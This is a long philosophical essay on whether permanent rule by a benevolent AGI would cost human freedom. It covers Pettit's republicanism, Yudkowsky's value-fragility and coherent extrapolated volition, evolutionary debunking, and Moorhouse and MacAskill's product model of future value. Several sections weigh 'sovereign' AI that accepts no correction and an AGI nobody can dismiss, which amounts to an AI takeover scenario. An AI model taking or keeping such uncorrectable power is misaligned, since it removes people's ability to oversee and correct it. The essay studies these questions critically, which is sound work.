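Other objections to AGI rule don't depend on domination. People can lack autonomy, meaning the ability to run their own lives by their own choices, even when they have no master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical community where well-known, non-arbitrary rules regulate life in the smallest detail. People there aren't at the mercy of anyone's whims, but they have little choice about how to live.

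The Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, is nearly the reverse. Immensely powerful AIs called Minds govern its worlds, according to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*. It has no money, and production exceeds every reasonable demand. Its human citizens mostly do as they please, but anyone who commits a serious enough crime gets a "slap drone", a supervising machine that the offender can't refuse, according to Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017).

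A typical Culture citizen has a wider choice of how to live than almost anyone alive today, yet she would still be unfree on Pettit's account. The argument from autonomy therefore counts against an AGI that narrows people's choices, but it doesn't rule out AGI control as such. It also counts against manipulation, because an AGI that understood people very well could leave every option open and still decide what they chose by controlling what they heard.

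Achievement would be harder to preserve. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers life in a "solved world", where technology can do everything that needs doing. Jobs would disappear first, but many leisure activities would lose their point too. People have less reason to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge in their heads. Bostrom thinks plenty might remain, including pleasure, activities that people value for their own sake, and purposes that they set themselves, as in a game. For example, people still play chess against each other even though computers are far better at it.

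Achievements that matter because somebody needed them would be harder to keep. A doctor who finds a cure that an AGI could have supplied last year has done something impressive, but her patients didn't need her to do it. This loss has little to do with who is in charge. An AI that cured every disease on human orders would make her just as redundant. An AGI in control could even leave some problems for people to solve, though they would be solving them only because it let them.

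In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky criticizes the Culture more directly over control. He asks whether people would rather remain the main characters in the story of intelligent life or have higher beings above them. Banks does give his human characters important missions, but *the culture novels as a dystopia*, a hostile reading, calls these a sham because the Minds could create avatars that would do the work better.

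Most people already have little influence on history, and find meaning in their families, friends and work, which a benevolent AGI could leave alone. So if people lose meaning merely because they no longer shape the future, the loss falls mainly on humanity as a whole, or on the few who would have shaped it. It isn't obvious that things can go badly for humanity as a whole while the lives of all its members go well.

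### Living under powers nobody chose

One reply is that people already live under powers they don't control. A single vote almost never decides an election, few people choose their country, and many employers can dismiss staff at will. Pettit agrees about the employers and wants laws to restrain them. But he argues that a state doesn't dominate people merely by existing, because no agent created or maintains the worldwide system that makes states inescapable. Whether a state dominates people depends on whether they jointly control its decisions. By the same reasoning, if control drifted to AGI without anyone planning it, the drift itself might not be domination, but unchecked use of the resulting power would be.

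The reply is strongest for people who live under a dictatorship and have little control to lose. Citizens of a working democracy have little power individually but a lot together, including the power to remove their rulers. An AGI that nobody could dismiss would take that power away, probably permanently.

People might also consent to AGI rule, but their consent wouldn't necessarily keep them free. Andrea consents to Bob's power and can end the arrangement, whereas a man who sells himself into slavery is still a slave even though he consented. Pettit holds that a hindrance reduces freedom even when the person welcomes it. Today's voters also can't consent on behalf of people born a thousand years from now.

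A right to leave is more promising, because later generations would still have it. Pettit counts the right to divorce among the protections against domination. A reader posting as conscious bob replied to Yudkowsky that people join and leave the Culture all the time, and that the Culture itself occasionally splits. The Culture also began as an exit by ships and habitats seeking independence from nation-states and commercial powers, according to Banks's *A few notes on The Culture*.

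But the right to leave protects people only if they have somewhere to go and the ruler can't stop them from leaving. A wife who needs her husband's permission to divorce him has little protection. If the hostile reading of the Culture is right and the Minds rule by physical strength and monitoring, its citizens likewise can leave only while the Minds let them. Under a single AGI that controlled everything, there would be nowhere to go. Several AGI-run communities that competed for residents would protect people better, provided none could stop people from moving.

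### Control as insurance

Some critics think republicans are just using obscure language to describe security against interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to William Paley in 1785. If the critics are right, control over an AGI matters only as protection against its mistakes, and people could in principle work out how much that protection is worth.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AGI's values are disastrously wrong, and that a right to dismiss it would prevent four-fifths of those disasters, reducing the risk to 1%. But people might also dismiss a good AGI and then cause a disaster themselves. Keeping the right would make them safer only if the chance of that is below 4%. If the AGI were more trustworthy, with only a 0.5% chance of disastrously wrong values, the right would reduce the risk by at most 0.4 percentage points, so a chance of misuse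 above 0.4% would outweigh the benefit.

Republican political theorists answer that a slave is still subject to a master even if that master is perfectly reliable. One way to test this is to imagine an AGI that everyone knows will never make a mistake or turn against them. If something important would still be missing, human control matters for more than protection against error and betrayal. But people's reactions to this case are hard to interpret, because real masters have never been so reliable and it is difficult to imagine one without remaining a little suspicious.

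Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shares the republican hesitation but doesn't rely on the theory behind it. He discusses "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to optimise the future even though it wouldn't accept correction from them. Even apart from the difficulty of building one, he doesn't think handing the world to a perfectly benevolent AI dictator is clearly an ideal end state. He would prefer humans to get safe help from superintelligent systems first and use it to decide which sovereigns to create, if any.

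Carlsmith acknowledges the objection that a perfectly benevolent ruler is ideal by definition, since it would deal with anything that made its rule less than ideal. He answers only with a "powerful contrary intuition". The objection has some force, because if AGI rule were bad for people, a perfectly benevolent AGI would take that into account and might step down. But stepping down wouldn't satisfy Pettit if the AGI could take power back whenever it liked. It would have to make itself unable to return to power, and people would then lose its protection in an emergency.

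### Which kinds of AGI control are acceptable?

| What matters | An AGI that people can dismiss | An AGI that nobody can dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom through popular control (Pettit) | Acceptable if the right works and everyone shares it | A loss of freedom, however kind the AGI is |
| Freedom through known rules (the procedural account) | Acceptable if the rules reliably bind it | Acceptable if the rules reliably bind it and leave it little discretion |
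| Optimal freedom (Luck) | Acceptable if it doesn't prevent justified interference | Acceptable if it interferes only when that is right |
| Autonomy | Acceptable if it leaves wide choice and doesn't manipulate people | The same |
| Achievement | Depends on what it leaves for people to do | The same |
| A human role in shaping the future | Acceptable if people still make some of the large decisions | Unacceptable |
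| Insurance against error | Better while the AGI's errors are the greater danger | Better once people's misuse of control is the greater danger |

Sparrow calls the arrival of even a friendly superintelligence disastrous. But the loss of control would be an existential catastrophe in itself only if it destroyed nearly all the value the future could have had. That would be true only if being free of a master were almost all that mattered, or if happiness, love and knowledge were worth very little without it. Pettit doesn't claim this, and accepts that there are other values. Many people have lived under masters, and it would be strange to say that this made their lives almost worthless. Permanent rule by a kind AGI could still be a serious loss, perhaps serious enough to keep the future from being near-best.

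## Which values would have to survive?

If nobody can remove an AGI from power, a great deal depends on what it cares about. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky looks for the values that matter most by imagining minds that have nearly every human value but lack one, and asking what each would do with the universe. His three examples lack, respectively, boredom, concern for conscious experience, and concern for anything outside the mind's own feelings. He thinks each of these minds would create a future of almost no worth.

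Whether he is right depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers mostly give one of three answers:

- *Hedonists* think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Everything else matters only through its effects on these.
- *Preference theorists* think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she ever finds out.
- *Objective-list theorists* think some things are good for people regardless of whether they want or enjoy them. One well-known list of things good in themselves, by the philosopher William Frankena, appears in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry. It starts with life, consciousness and activity, moves on to health, pleasure and happiness, and then has 25 more items.

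### A mind that never gets bored

A mind without boredom would search for the best experience it could have. Once further searching was no longer worthwhile, it would forever repeat the best one it had found.

Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that an intelligent machine need not share the human desire for novelty. A machine that makes paperclips would explore, because otherwise it would miss better methods, but only while exploring led to more paperclips. At first it would put a lot of effort into finding better ways to harvest the stars. As improvements became rarer it would search less, and it would spend the rest of time using the best method it knew. People, however, want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use contraception.

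People don't want novelty in everything. They don't mind that breathing is repetitive or that the laws of physics stay the same, and a scientist shouldn't get bored of changing her mind in response to evidence. Yudkowsky thinks the novelty that matters lies between such constants and superficial variation, in activities that teach people something they didn't already know. Playing the same level of a video game for ever doesn't qualify, even if the colours change slightly each time.

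A hedonist has no reason to regret the repetitive future if the experience doesn't fade and the millionth repeat counts as much as the first. Variety would make that future worse, since any change from the best experience would be to a lesser one. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium" (matter that does nothing but feel pleasure) once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

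A preference theorist first has to decide whose preferences count. Most people alive today want varied lives, so a machine that forced repetition on them would frustrate their preferences. But if it filled the universe with new minds that wanted only the one repeated experience, each of those minds would get what it wanted. A preference theorist can condemn that future only if the wishes of people alive today can outweigh those of far more new minds. Objective-list theorists can object more simply that this future has pleasure but no learning, discovery or achievement.

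Yudkowsky may overestimate how much novelty people want. Another reader replied that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and a fan of video games contrasted players who enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with players who always need the newest Final Fantasy. But even the Mario Kart players don't want to repeat one identical race forever. A good future could give different people very different amounts of novelty, as long as everyone who wants novelty gets some.

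### Activity that nobody feels

Yudkowsky next imagines a mind that makes real discoveries in a universe where nothing is conscious, including the mind itself, so nobody enjoys them. He doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

Hedonists agree that this future contains nothing good, but they also think it contains nothing bad, so they would rank it below a happy future and above one with more pain than pleasure.

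For preference theorists, the answer depends on what counts as wanting something. If having a goal and pursuing it is enough, then a universe of unconscious machines that succeed in making paperclips is going very well for those machines. Preference theorists who find that absurd can add that only the preferences of conscious beings matter, but then how well things go for a being depends on whether it is conscious as well as on whether it gets what it wants.

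Objective-list theorists can disagree about whether anything has value without consciousness. Frankena's list includes consciousness as one item among many, which suggests that knowledge or achievement might keep some value without it. Others would say that nothing on the list is worth having unless somebody experiences it.

This loss might also be the hardest to notice, because unconscious machines could talk about feelings as fluently as people do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reports that a growing number of observers suspect that chatbots are conscious, but argues that they aren't, because they have no vulnerable body to keep alive. If the observers are wrong, people who replaced themselves with such systems might create Bostrom's unconscious civilisation by mistake.

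### Success that is only a feeling

The last mind keeps the feelings that people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar example to argue against hedonism. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life.

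For a hedonist, again, nothing is missing. Preference theorists can object more firmly here than they could to repetition, because a doctor who wants to cure a disease doesn't get what she wants by falsely believing that she has cured it. But an AGI could avoid this objection, as before, by creating minds that want only the feeling. On an objective list theory, knowledge, friendship and achievement are lost and only pleasure remains.

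This loss would come from having a friend who is an illusion, not merely from living inside a computer. If two people become friends in a simulated city, their friendship is as real as any other.

Hedonists therefore don't count two of Yudkowsky's three losses as real losses. They could also see a civilisation of artists, scientists and devoted friends as a terrible waste, because it uses most of its resources for things other than pleasure. Yudkowsky's examples show what someone who cares about novelty and truth stands to lose, but they don't show that hedonists are wrong. The case for preserving consciousness is stronger, because hedonists' values require it as much as his do.

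Yudkowsky calls it a fool's errand to name the few most important human qualities, but *In Praise of Boredom* lists his top three as sympathy, boredom and consciousness. If he had removed sympathy in the same way, each mind might have a varied, conscious and truthful life while ignoring the agony of other minds.

### Should an AGI keep today's values or the means of changing them?

Nobody has a complete list of what matters, and people have often been confidently wrong about it. Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. An AGI that preserved the values of 2026 forever could make the same mistake.

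Letting values change without any limits is no better. Most changes aren't improvements, and an AGI would influence how people's values changed. It couldn't just predict what civilisation will believe in a thousand years and adopt that, because by then people might have accidentally made themselves happy but stupid while trying to improve their brains.

*Value is Fragile* therefore asks for a future that inherits people's "metamorals" as well as their morals. Yudkowsky doesn't define the word there, but he seems to mean the standards by which people judge and revise their moral views. Someone who favours her own tribe may also believe that she should treat like cases alike, and that belief can lead her to stop favouring her tribe. He argues that only such a standard distinguishes an improvement from a random change, and that it exists in human brains and won't arise in a machine on its own.

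### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to use those standards. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

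Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI predicts what people would want if four things were different:

1. *They knew more*, as in the case of the boxes.
2. *They thought faster.* A man planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
3. *They were more like the people they wish they were.* Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Really he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the plan isn't part of his volition.
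4. *They had grown up further together.* People form their values partly by living with each other, so the AI shouldn't predict what each of them would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI then acts on the wishes that people would share. A strong, settled wish among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one among 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. People's own views about which of their desires should count also affect the result, and if they would prefer a completely different procedure, the AI switches to that. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic" for finding out what people would want to build.

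Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He was still changing his mind about some of these rules when he published them.

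Unlike an AI given a fixed list of principles, an AI following CEV is also supposed to predict whether people would come to regret its plans, and change them if so. But it would need an excellent model of human minds, and even terms like "knew more" have values built into them. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at a powerful AI and recommends starting with one that carries out a limited task.

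### What if people's wishes don't converge?

Arbital describes the hope that people who disagree about values could still agree on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle the matter by experiment. But an electron has the same mass whoever measures it, whereas people who reflect on their values might reach different conclusions.

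More knowledge can change what people want as well as how they try to get it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game behaves on a very large board. It isn't obvious which interests the hunter-gatherer would have if he knew what the computer scientist knows. *CEV*, a critical post, argues that extrapolation makes agreement harder because people resemble each other more in their concrete, everyday choices than in their abstract ideals, and asking who they wish they were brings in the ideals. One reply suggests working out what people agree on before extrapolating. That might produce more agreement, but it could also preserve prejudices that nearly everyone shares today.

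One person's reflection could also lead to several different conclusions. A woman who hears the best case for equality before the best case for liberty might reach a different view than if she had heard them in the opposite order. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He worries that this view is circular, because choosing how to idealise someone seems to require the values that idealising was supposed to supply. He also worries that it is indeterminate, because different ways of idealising may give different answers, and passive, because waiting for a hypothetical self to decide can be a way of avoiding the decision.

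*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a page on the Alignment Forum, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated volitions agree, and keep acceptable options open where they don't. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. According to the page, disagreement even about the paperclips would suggest that the programmers had defined volition badly.

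This is a good answer if the aim is to avoid an existential catastrophe, because agreement on a few values may be enough to keep people alive, free and able to go on thinking. It does less to secure a near-best future, since people might agree on all the basics and still disagree about what to do with most of the galaxies, which could hold nearly all the value at stake. An optimist in the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects such conflicts to be mild, because people's selfish wishes mostly concern their own lives and there would be plenty of room for everyone to live differently. The same discussion includes the more ambitious hope that reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusions. Another participant had called this "literally false", but nobody has tested it.

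The way the AI combines people's wishes can also go badly wrong. Thomas Cederborg found a problem, now acknowledged on Arbital, with one proposal. People's representatives would bargain over the future, and if they couldn't agree, one of them would become dictator at random. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the others have a 99% chance of heaven, worth +1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100. That averages −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would accept almost any deal, including one that gave the 1% nearly everything.

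### Did evolution give people the wrong values?

Some philosophers doubt that people's present values deserve to survive. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this doubt with an example. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true by luck, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

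Evolutionary debunking arguments question whether we can trust our moral beliefs, given that natural selection shaped them. An animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors with that reaction were less likely to poison themselves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes such reactions as stand-ins for natural selection, because they stop the animal from making a bad choice that could kill it. If people's sense of right and wrong developed similarly, it reflects what helped their ancestors survive and have children, which may not match what is morally right.

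Some versions of the argument cast doubt on particular values, such as revenge, selfishness or putting one's own species first. If they work, an AGI that preserved today's values would preserve some that people have no good reason to hold. Other versions cast doubt on every moral value at once, which is too broad to be useful, because someone who distrusts all her values has no way to choose better ones. Even telling an AGI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, relies on a moral judgement. Dale and Saad consider these broader versions arguably the least plausible.

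One response is that morality depends on people's own attitudes, so evolution couldn't have led them away from an independent truth. That helps, but it doesn't protect every value. Suppose the right values are those people would accept after full reflection. A man who believes that wasting food is always wrong would then be mistaken if people would drop that belief once they understood how it evolved.

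Unlike a fixed copy of today's values, CEV can take such discoveries into account, because an AI that predicts what well-informed people would want must predict how they would react to learning where their values came from. But an AI might also reject too many values because of their origins. Dale and Saad imagine one that rejects prejudice against animals because it grew out of tribal instincts, and then rejects people's special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

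They would therefore prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much. A bad response to a philosophical argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and even a correct one won't fix an AI that is already dangerous. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. As a test, they would tell three AIs, perhaps a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense, that people believe early death is bad only because they evolved to. The AIs would then vote on whether to kill someone, who doesn't actually exist, in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing.

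Their preference for caution makes sense while people can still correct the AI's mistakes, and they want people to be able to do so. In an AGI-controlled future where nobody can correct the AI, changing too little could also be a permanent mistake, and a parliament that can't agree on anything leaves existing harms in place.

### Blind spots about suffering

Leighton and Veldran (2026) worry about those harms in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*. They argue that an AI could do enormous damage by correctly adopting people's values, because those values don't give enough priority to preventing suffering. Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild animals and their suffering to new places, or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product of its other work. Their argument requires only that severe suffering matters a great deal and that people now tolerate far too much of it,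 so it doesn't depend on any theory of how values evolved.

Some evidence suggests that the neglect has already reached AI policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically leaves out animals' interests and, in the rare cases where it mentions animals, usually treats them as resources or parts of an ecosystem. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* likewise argues that suffering gets little attention compared with security or economic disruption.

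But what people do isn't always a good guide to what they value. Many people who buy factory-farmed meat dislike cruelty, and might change their minds if they knew more or the alternatives were better. CEV was meant to handle such cases. Yudkowsky suggested that later generations might be horrified that people once kept chimpanzees in cages, or sent children to school. Arbital adds that hardly anyone in a world with superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

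CEV would protect animals only if enough humans would care about them after reflection. If people would still be indifferent to suffering in the wild, Leighton and Veldran would have no reason to expect a good result from CEV. They recommend responsible human control over AI, but they also consider human values a large part of the problem, so control would help only if people used the time it gave them to improve those values. Preventing suffering can't be the only goal, because a powerful AI could achieve it by killing everything that feels, which they also list as a risk.

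An AGI therefore can't keep only the ability to revise values, because it would have nothing to judge the revisions by. It would need enough of people's present concerns to recognise an improvement, and enough freedom to give some of them up. The table lists the main candidates. Few people think all of them are indispensable, and people disagree about how to rank them.

| Value | Who considers it indispensable | A future without it |
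|---|---|---|
| Conscious experience | Hedonists, Yudkowsky and many objective-list theorists | Machines build and discover things, and nobody feels anything |
| Pleasure | Hedonists | Conscious minds do impressive work that none of them enjoys |
| Novelty | Yudkowsky, and objective-list theorists who prize discovery | Minds repeat the best known experience for ever |
| Contact with reality | Yudkowsky, many objective-list theorists, and preference theorists if people want it | People feel loved and successful but are neither |
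| Getting what one wants | Preference theorists | An AGI gives people pleasant lives that they would never have chosen |
| Sympathy | Yudkowsky | Happy minds ignore the misery around them |
| Preventing suffering | Leighton and Veldran, and hedonists as half of their theory | A rich civilisation runs on factory farms or suffering digital minds |
| Self-government | Republicans such as Pettit, as a condition of freedom | People live well for as long as an AGI allows it |
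| The ability to revise values | Yudkowsky; Dale and Saad want AI's moral mistakes to stay correctable | An AGI enforces the moral mistakes of one century for ever |

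## If one value is lost, is almost everything lost?

Few people would give up consciousness, novelty or sympathy, but an AGI might neglect one of them while getting everything else right. The resulting future could be very good or nearly worthless, depending on how values combine.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose ten values matter equally, and a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each. We could judge the future by the average of its scores or by their product.

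| Scores on ten values | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

The future that almost completely fails on one value scores slightly better than the one that falls a little short on everything if we average the scores for each value, but seven times worse if we multiply them.

How much is lost seems to depend on which value is lost. People who think value is fragile sometimes compare it to a phone number, since getting one of ten digits wrong doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to the one you wanted. But phone companies don't try to give similar people similar numbers. Values seem more like a map reference, where a mistake in the last digit puts a hiker a few metres from her hut and a mistake in the first puts her in the wrong part of the country. For a hedonist, consciousness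 is a first digit, because nothing is worth having unless somebody feels it. Music is probably a late digit, since a person who never hears any can still have a very good life.

Even when values multiply, losing one destroys everything only if its score can fall to zero. Suppose a world with no novelty is worth half as much as the same world with plenty of it. Then an AGI that neglects novelty can lose at most half of that world's value. Much of the disagreement about fragility is therefore about how low each score can go. Moderate losses also compound quickly, and losing five values that each halve the total would leave about 3% of it.

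### Moral catastrophes, past and present

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of the future is probably more like a product of several factors than a sum, and that most futures in which humanity survives fall far short of the best. They first point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. These wrongs came from what people believed, not from a lack of resources, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong.

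Today's world may also have lost much of the value it could have had. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year, which might cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare. People who don't care about farm animals often see some other catastrophe. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none.

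This shows that a society can go badly wrong without noticing, which is worrying if an AGI learns its values from one. It is weaker evidence that values multiply. Slavery would also make a society worse if values were averaged, and it didn't make everything else in slave-owning societies worthless. Wealth and technology might also solve most of today's problems. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has chronic pain but is otherwise satisfied with his life. His life is far from ideal now, but a cure would bring it close.

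### What could be wrong with a common-sense utopia?

"No Easy Eutopia" uses a thought experiment, the common-sense utopia, to test whether wealth and freedom would be enough. It describes a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy, free people who can choose among many cultures, and where animals and digital minds suffer very little. Many people would say that such a world could hardly be much better.

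Moorhouse and MacAskill list choices that could still cost this world much of its potential, even if nobody who lived there complained:

- *Population.* If total welfare is what matters, this world may have far too few people. But some theories count only the welfare above a certain threshold and subtract any shortfall. On those theories, a huge population of less happy people could be the mistake.
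- *Digital minds.* If people own them like software, they may be much worse off than they could have been. If they get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
- *Space.* If settlers can claim whatever they reach first, a few people may end up owning nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share, many will waste theirs. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, which others would consider the greatest waste of all.
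- *Time.* A civilisation that discounts the future by 2% a year cares about 20,000 times less about a good year five centuries away than about a good year now. It might quickly use up resources that could have done far more good later.

A society could also ban the best experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Often no choice is safe, because what one moral theory requires is a disaster according to another. An AGI that gave everyone what they asked for wouldn't avoid these mistakes, since few people would ask it for a larger population or a different discount rate.

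### A product model of the future

If these choices are factors between 0 and 1 that multiply together, a single low one can bring the product close to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six factors that average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021, because one of them is 0.03.

They also consider a model with five factors, each scored independently, with every score from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

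Wealth seems to be fragile in roughly this sense, since people who do well on everything that makes someone rich, including luck, end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine someone with severe depression whose life is going well in every other way. Her wellbeing might be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone with an exceptionally good life. That example supports only moderate fragility, because a typical life is worth much more than nothing.

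### Easygoing and fussy views

The model assumes that values multiply, so it can't show that they do. In their other argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill go through different kinds of moral view and ask how many futures are close to the best according to each. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They then consider the futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. A view is *easygoing* if many of these futures are worth at least 0.5, and *fussy* if very few are, say under 1%.

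*Unbounded views* set no limit on how good the universe could be. On the most plausible of them, including total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce about twice the value. On these "linear" views, a future's value depends heavily on its scale. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

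Linear views are also fussy about how civilisation uses its resources, because the best uses are probably far better than almost all others. In one preliminary survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating, but note that other kinds of mind might feel much more than humans can. Perhaps the best use of resources is a brief moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube, repeated across the universe. If so, linear views imply that a universe full of free and happy people would lose nearly all the value it could have had.

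Linear views also rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people find this ranking absurd.

*Bounded views* avoid this by setting a ceiling on value, but if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, the view is still fussy in practice. The universe is enormous and probably contains many alien civilisations, so humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises in almost a straight line even if it eventually levels off, so doubling what humanity does would still roughly double the value it adds.

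The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. A fairly small civilisation might then get close to it, but that depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose *x* units of good or bad count for *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1. The order of the calculation then affects which future is better:

| Method | 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 5 units of good, none of bad |
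|---|---|---|
| Apply the ceiling to good and bad separately, then subtract | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Subtract first, then apply the ceiling | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The separate method is very sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5, halfway to the ceiling of 1. If good and bad count equally, one star system of misery scores −0.5. A happy civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars would then score below 0.5 if one of those star systems were miserable. That is the same proportion as four millionths of a cent out of the world's $400 trillion of wealth.

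Subtracting the bad from the good first gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the happiness elsewhere, adding a single happy star system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. Views with a ceiling on the difference humanity makes can also rank one option above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value in the universe.

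Very bad futures are a further problem for the view. If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, even a small risk of a terrible one can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, so the view may imply that extinction is better. If there is a limit, the view implies that in a world already close to it, a small chance of a little happiness would justify vast amounts of extra suffering.

These problems are real, but they don't show that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. Most people who would be delighted with a common-sense utopia would deny that one miserable star system could take away half the value of a universe of happy ones. They could fairly treat that result as a reason to reject the separate method. Linear views also have an absurd consequence, the 0.001% gamble. Every view on the list implies something hard to believe, so we have to decide which implication is least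 bad, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

### When people don't know which view is right

Someone who isn't sure which view is correct could try averaging the values they assign. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who gives equal weight to each of three views, one unbounded and two bounded. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded one. The average is 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great.

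But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this meant that the best feasible future was over a billion times better than it had seemed. Someone who still gave that future a value of 1 would have to shrink the value of everything else on the unbounded view by the same factor, so the view would have almost no influence on ordinary choices. It would be strange if the view on which scale matters most lost its influence because we discovered that there was far more to gain.

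Other methods give the unbounded view more influence and so lead to fussier conclusions, but they rank options differently. For example, a safe option might have a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of the best future and extinction. An ambitious option might have a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. Under one method, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction. Under another, the two options are about equally good, and under a third, the ambitious one is much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid drawing strong conclusions from this. Because there is no settled way to choose among these methods, moral uncertainty only weakly supports being fussy.

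### Far below the best and still excellent

If a linear view is right, a common-sense utopia that never left the solar system would be worth less than a billionth of the best feasible future. The fraction is tiny because civilisation could have achieved so much more. The utopia's people would still be wonderfully happy, and their world would be far better than ours.

On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to resources, a common-sense utopia that could never settle other galaxies would technically be an existential catastrophe. But unlike extinction or a planet full of misery, it would have none of the death, suffering or emptiness that most worry people who fear a future controlled by AGI.

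Falling short of the best future could still lose more expected value than the risk of catastrophe does. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, and that if it does, it achieves 10% of the best feasible value. Removing the risk entirely would add 2% of the best feasible value in expectation, because it would make a 10% future 20 percentage points more likely. Making every surviving future ideal would add 72%, 36 times as much. But if surviving futures were already worth 90% of the best, removing the risk would add 18% and perfecting those futures only 8%. His conclusion therefore depends on the fussy view being roughly right. He also admits that improving surviving futures may be much harder than preventing disasters.

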